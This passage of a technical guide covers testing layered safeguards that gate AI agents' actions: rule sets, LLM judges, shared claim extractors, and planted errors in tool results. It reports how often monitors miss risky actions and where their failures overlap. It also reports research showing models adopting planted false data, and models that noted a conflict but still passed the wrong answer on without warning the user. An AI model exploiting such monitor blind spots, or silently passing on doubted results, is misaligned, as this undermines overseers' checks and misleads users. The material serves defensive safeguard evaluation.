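P is the share of actions that both layers miss, and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. Together, the rules and Opus are equivalent to 2.06 layers, while Haiku and Opus are equivalent to 1.32. If a request for review counts as a miss, any two of the four judges are equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules with one judge are equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1. Using judges from different companies had no clear benefit. Some actions are probably hard for every judge, but the data were not enough to determine how much of the overlap this explains.

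How the tester counts requests for review can change the conclusion. GPT-5.5 asked for a review of 47 of the 560 actions. Its miss rate is 1.4% if a person handles those requests and 9.8% if nobody does. A test report should give both rates unless the safeguard has a human reviewer.

A layer's accuracy is also a poor guide to what it adds to the others. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting reviews as misses. But they caught none of the actions that any group of three judges had missed, because those judges already caught nearly everything the new rules did. The tester should therefore measure the complete safeguard with and without each layer.

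The near-perfect result for the rules and Opus may not carry over to other actions. The developers had tuned or extended the rules using two of the three collections of actions. On the third, the rules missed 52.9%. On a set of risky code from another team, every layer missed most cases, and the pairs that included the rules were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. Yang also ran a formal test but could not establish that the rules and judges were independent. Nobody wrote these actions to get past these layers, so the results don't show how the layers would perform against deliberate manipulation.

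Even keeping the model the same takes some care. The provider used Opus 4.8 to answer 50 of 112 batches of requests for Claude Opus 5, and in 36 of those 50, only the field naming the model showed the change. A tester who doesn't log this field could mistake a change of model for the effect of a planted error.

### When both layers read the same claim

Yang's layers all read the proposed action directly. In a safeguard built on extracted claims, two layers may instead receive the same claim from one extractor. If that claim is wrong, both can fail even if they work in completely different ways.

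Suppose the extractor makes 1% of dangerous cases look safe, and both layers then allow them because nothing in the claim suggests a problem. On the other 99%, each layer independently misses 10%. The pair misses:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 1.99%

This is twice the 1% predicted by multiplying 10% by 10%. Better layers can't bring the result below 1%, because they all receive the wrong claim. The table compares this with a design in which one layer reads the source itself and makes errors independently of the extractor.

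| Each layer misses | Simple multiplication | Both read the claim | One reads the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00% | 1.99% | 1.09% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 1.25% | 0.30% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 1.01% | 0.02% |

If both layers rely on the same extracted claims, cutting each layer's error rate from 10% to 1% only halves the number of false passes. If one layer reads the source instead, the same improvement removes about 98% of them. This is another reason to read the lock file with a parser.

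A planted error can show whether two layers share a claim. The tester first changes the claim as it leaves the extractor. If both layers switch from "block" to "allow", the tester repeats the test but changes only the copy that one layer receives. If the other layer then blocks the action, the shared claim caused both failures. Testing each layer separately on correct claims would not reveal this shared dependence.

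### How agents respond to planted errors

Agents cope better with a broken tool than with a working tool that returns wrong data. *AgentCheck* (2026) changed tool responses in twelve ways and tested five agent configurations. On average, the agents passed 86% to 100% of the tests for each type of execution fault, but only 42% to 52% for each type of data fault.

The plausibility of the data also matters. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) planted errors in three kinds of tool result: web search results for factual questions, document summaries from another agent, and the output of code run to solve arithmetic problems. They then counted how often 14 models used the errors in their final answers. The last column covers only questions that a model usually answered correctly without the tool.

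| Tool result | Planted error | Models used it | Used it despite knowing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | A plausible wrong answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Web search | An invented name or absurd number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Web search | The answer to another question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Summary | One main claim replaced | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Summary | One false claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code output | A number changed by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
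| Code output | A number changed by a factor of 2 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

For example, when the question was who the German chancellor is, the plausible error was Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor, and the unrelated error was "11". A test that plants only absurd version numbers would therefore make a safeguard look much better than a test that changes 2.4.1 to 2.4.2. In a smaller test of plausible search errors, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 used the wrong answer in 49% to 59% of cases, though newer models may do better.

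In the experiment closest to claim extraction, seven models answered questions about a long document using only a report on it. They answered 99.2% correctly when the report was correct. When the researchers replaced one decisive sentence with a false one, the models gave the planted answer in 94.7% of cases. On tasks that combined a fact from one tool with a calculation from another, six models solved over 98% when the tools worked correctly, but only 20% to 26% when both returned plausible errors.

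Where the tester plants the error also affects the result. Six models used wrong numbers in 40.2% of cases when the numbers came from running code, but in only 1.8% when the user supplied them in the prompt. A planted claim should therefore enter through the same channel as the extractor's real output.

A model's reasoning can also be misleading. Two Qwen models noted a conflict in 88% to 96% of the arithmetic runs where they then gave the wrong number. Across search and arithmetic, the 14 models warned the user in only 4.2% of the answers that contained a planted error. The tester should record such doubts but count a false pass whenever the dangerous action goes ahead. Telling the models to verify conflicting results reduced how often they used planted errors by 4 to 10 percentage points, depending on the tool.

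### Following an error through several stages

In *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, Wang (2026) planted content at the first of four stages, all using GPT-4o-mini. The stages planned a task, carried it out, added specialist work and validated the result. The planted content could reach later stages through messages, tool results or shared stored data. In 100 runs, it affected the output of the first stage 40 times, the second 47 times, the third 72 times and the last 75 times.

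These rates don't predict how a wrong version number would spread, because the planted content also included preferences and instructions, which a model may treat as orders. In the agent chains that Jamshidi and colleagues studied, unsupported claims became less common from one agent to the next. The tester should measure each stage of the safeguard instead of assuming that errors grow or shrink.

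A check between stages reduced the share of affected final outputs from 75% to 0%, but it compared each output with a reference produced before the error was planted, which a safeguard in use does not have. In a separate test of eight models, a fresh model call checked the answer without seeing the planted content and reduced that content's effect by 20% to 79%, with a median of 36.5%. The second result is probably a better guide to what a safeguard can achieve in use.

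The effect of an error can also appear late. Two small Qwen models ignored a planted false fact at first but repeated it in all five runs 20 turns later. If a safeguard stores claims in memory, the tester should check later sessions as well as the next action.

The scoring method needs its own test. Wang found that a keyword search wrongly counted many corrections as errors, because a sentence such as "The capital is NOT Lyon, it's Paris" contains the planted word. Measured against an LLM judge, the search had a false-positive rate of 83% on planted facts. Wang also reports a larger test in which planted content affected all 20 models, in 20% to 100% of runs, but that test relied partly on keywords, so some of its rates may be too high. When testing a gate, the tester can avoid this problem by reading the gate's decision from the log instead of searching the text for "2.4.2".

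### How planted errors differ from natural ones

A safeguard may catch planted errors more easily than the ones its extractor makes on its own. The text-to-SQL study planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, with 60 of each. Checks written in ordinary code withheld every planted error of the kind they were designed for, and checks by an LLM withheld 70% to 90%. But the system withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers its model produced on its own. The planted errors came from the same list as the checks, so they favoured the system.

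The mix of errors can have the same effect. A check that only looks for the extracted number in the source misses every swap between two versions. If half the planted errors are swaps and the rest are invented numbers, the check catches 50% of them. If 90% of the extractor's natural errors are swaps, the check catches only 10% in use. The tester should report the catch rate for each kind of error and weight it by how often the audit found that kind.

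*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) offers a way to test whether planted errors cover the natural ones. The researchers collected 100 multiplication attempts in which a model had made a mistake. For each attempt, they generated 10,000 artificial errors at the same point and found that these nearly always included the model's own mistake. But training on artificial errors still failed to teach models to correct themselves, so a close match between planted and natural errors doesn't guarantee that a model will respond to both in the same way.

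Natural errors may also occur on inputs that are hard for the later stages, as in the Irabu experiment. A tester who plants errors only in clear lock files and short advisories would miss this effect.

The best addition to a planted set is a collection of natural errors, meaning errors the extractor really made, each with its source text. The tester can run the later layers on these errors in the same way and report the results separately. If natural errors get through more often than planted errors of the same kind, the tester should use the rate for natural errors. The tester needs to collect new natural errors whenever the extraction model changes.
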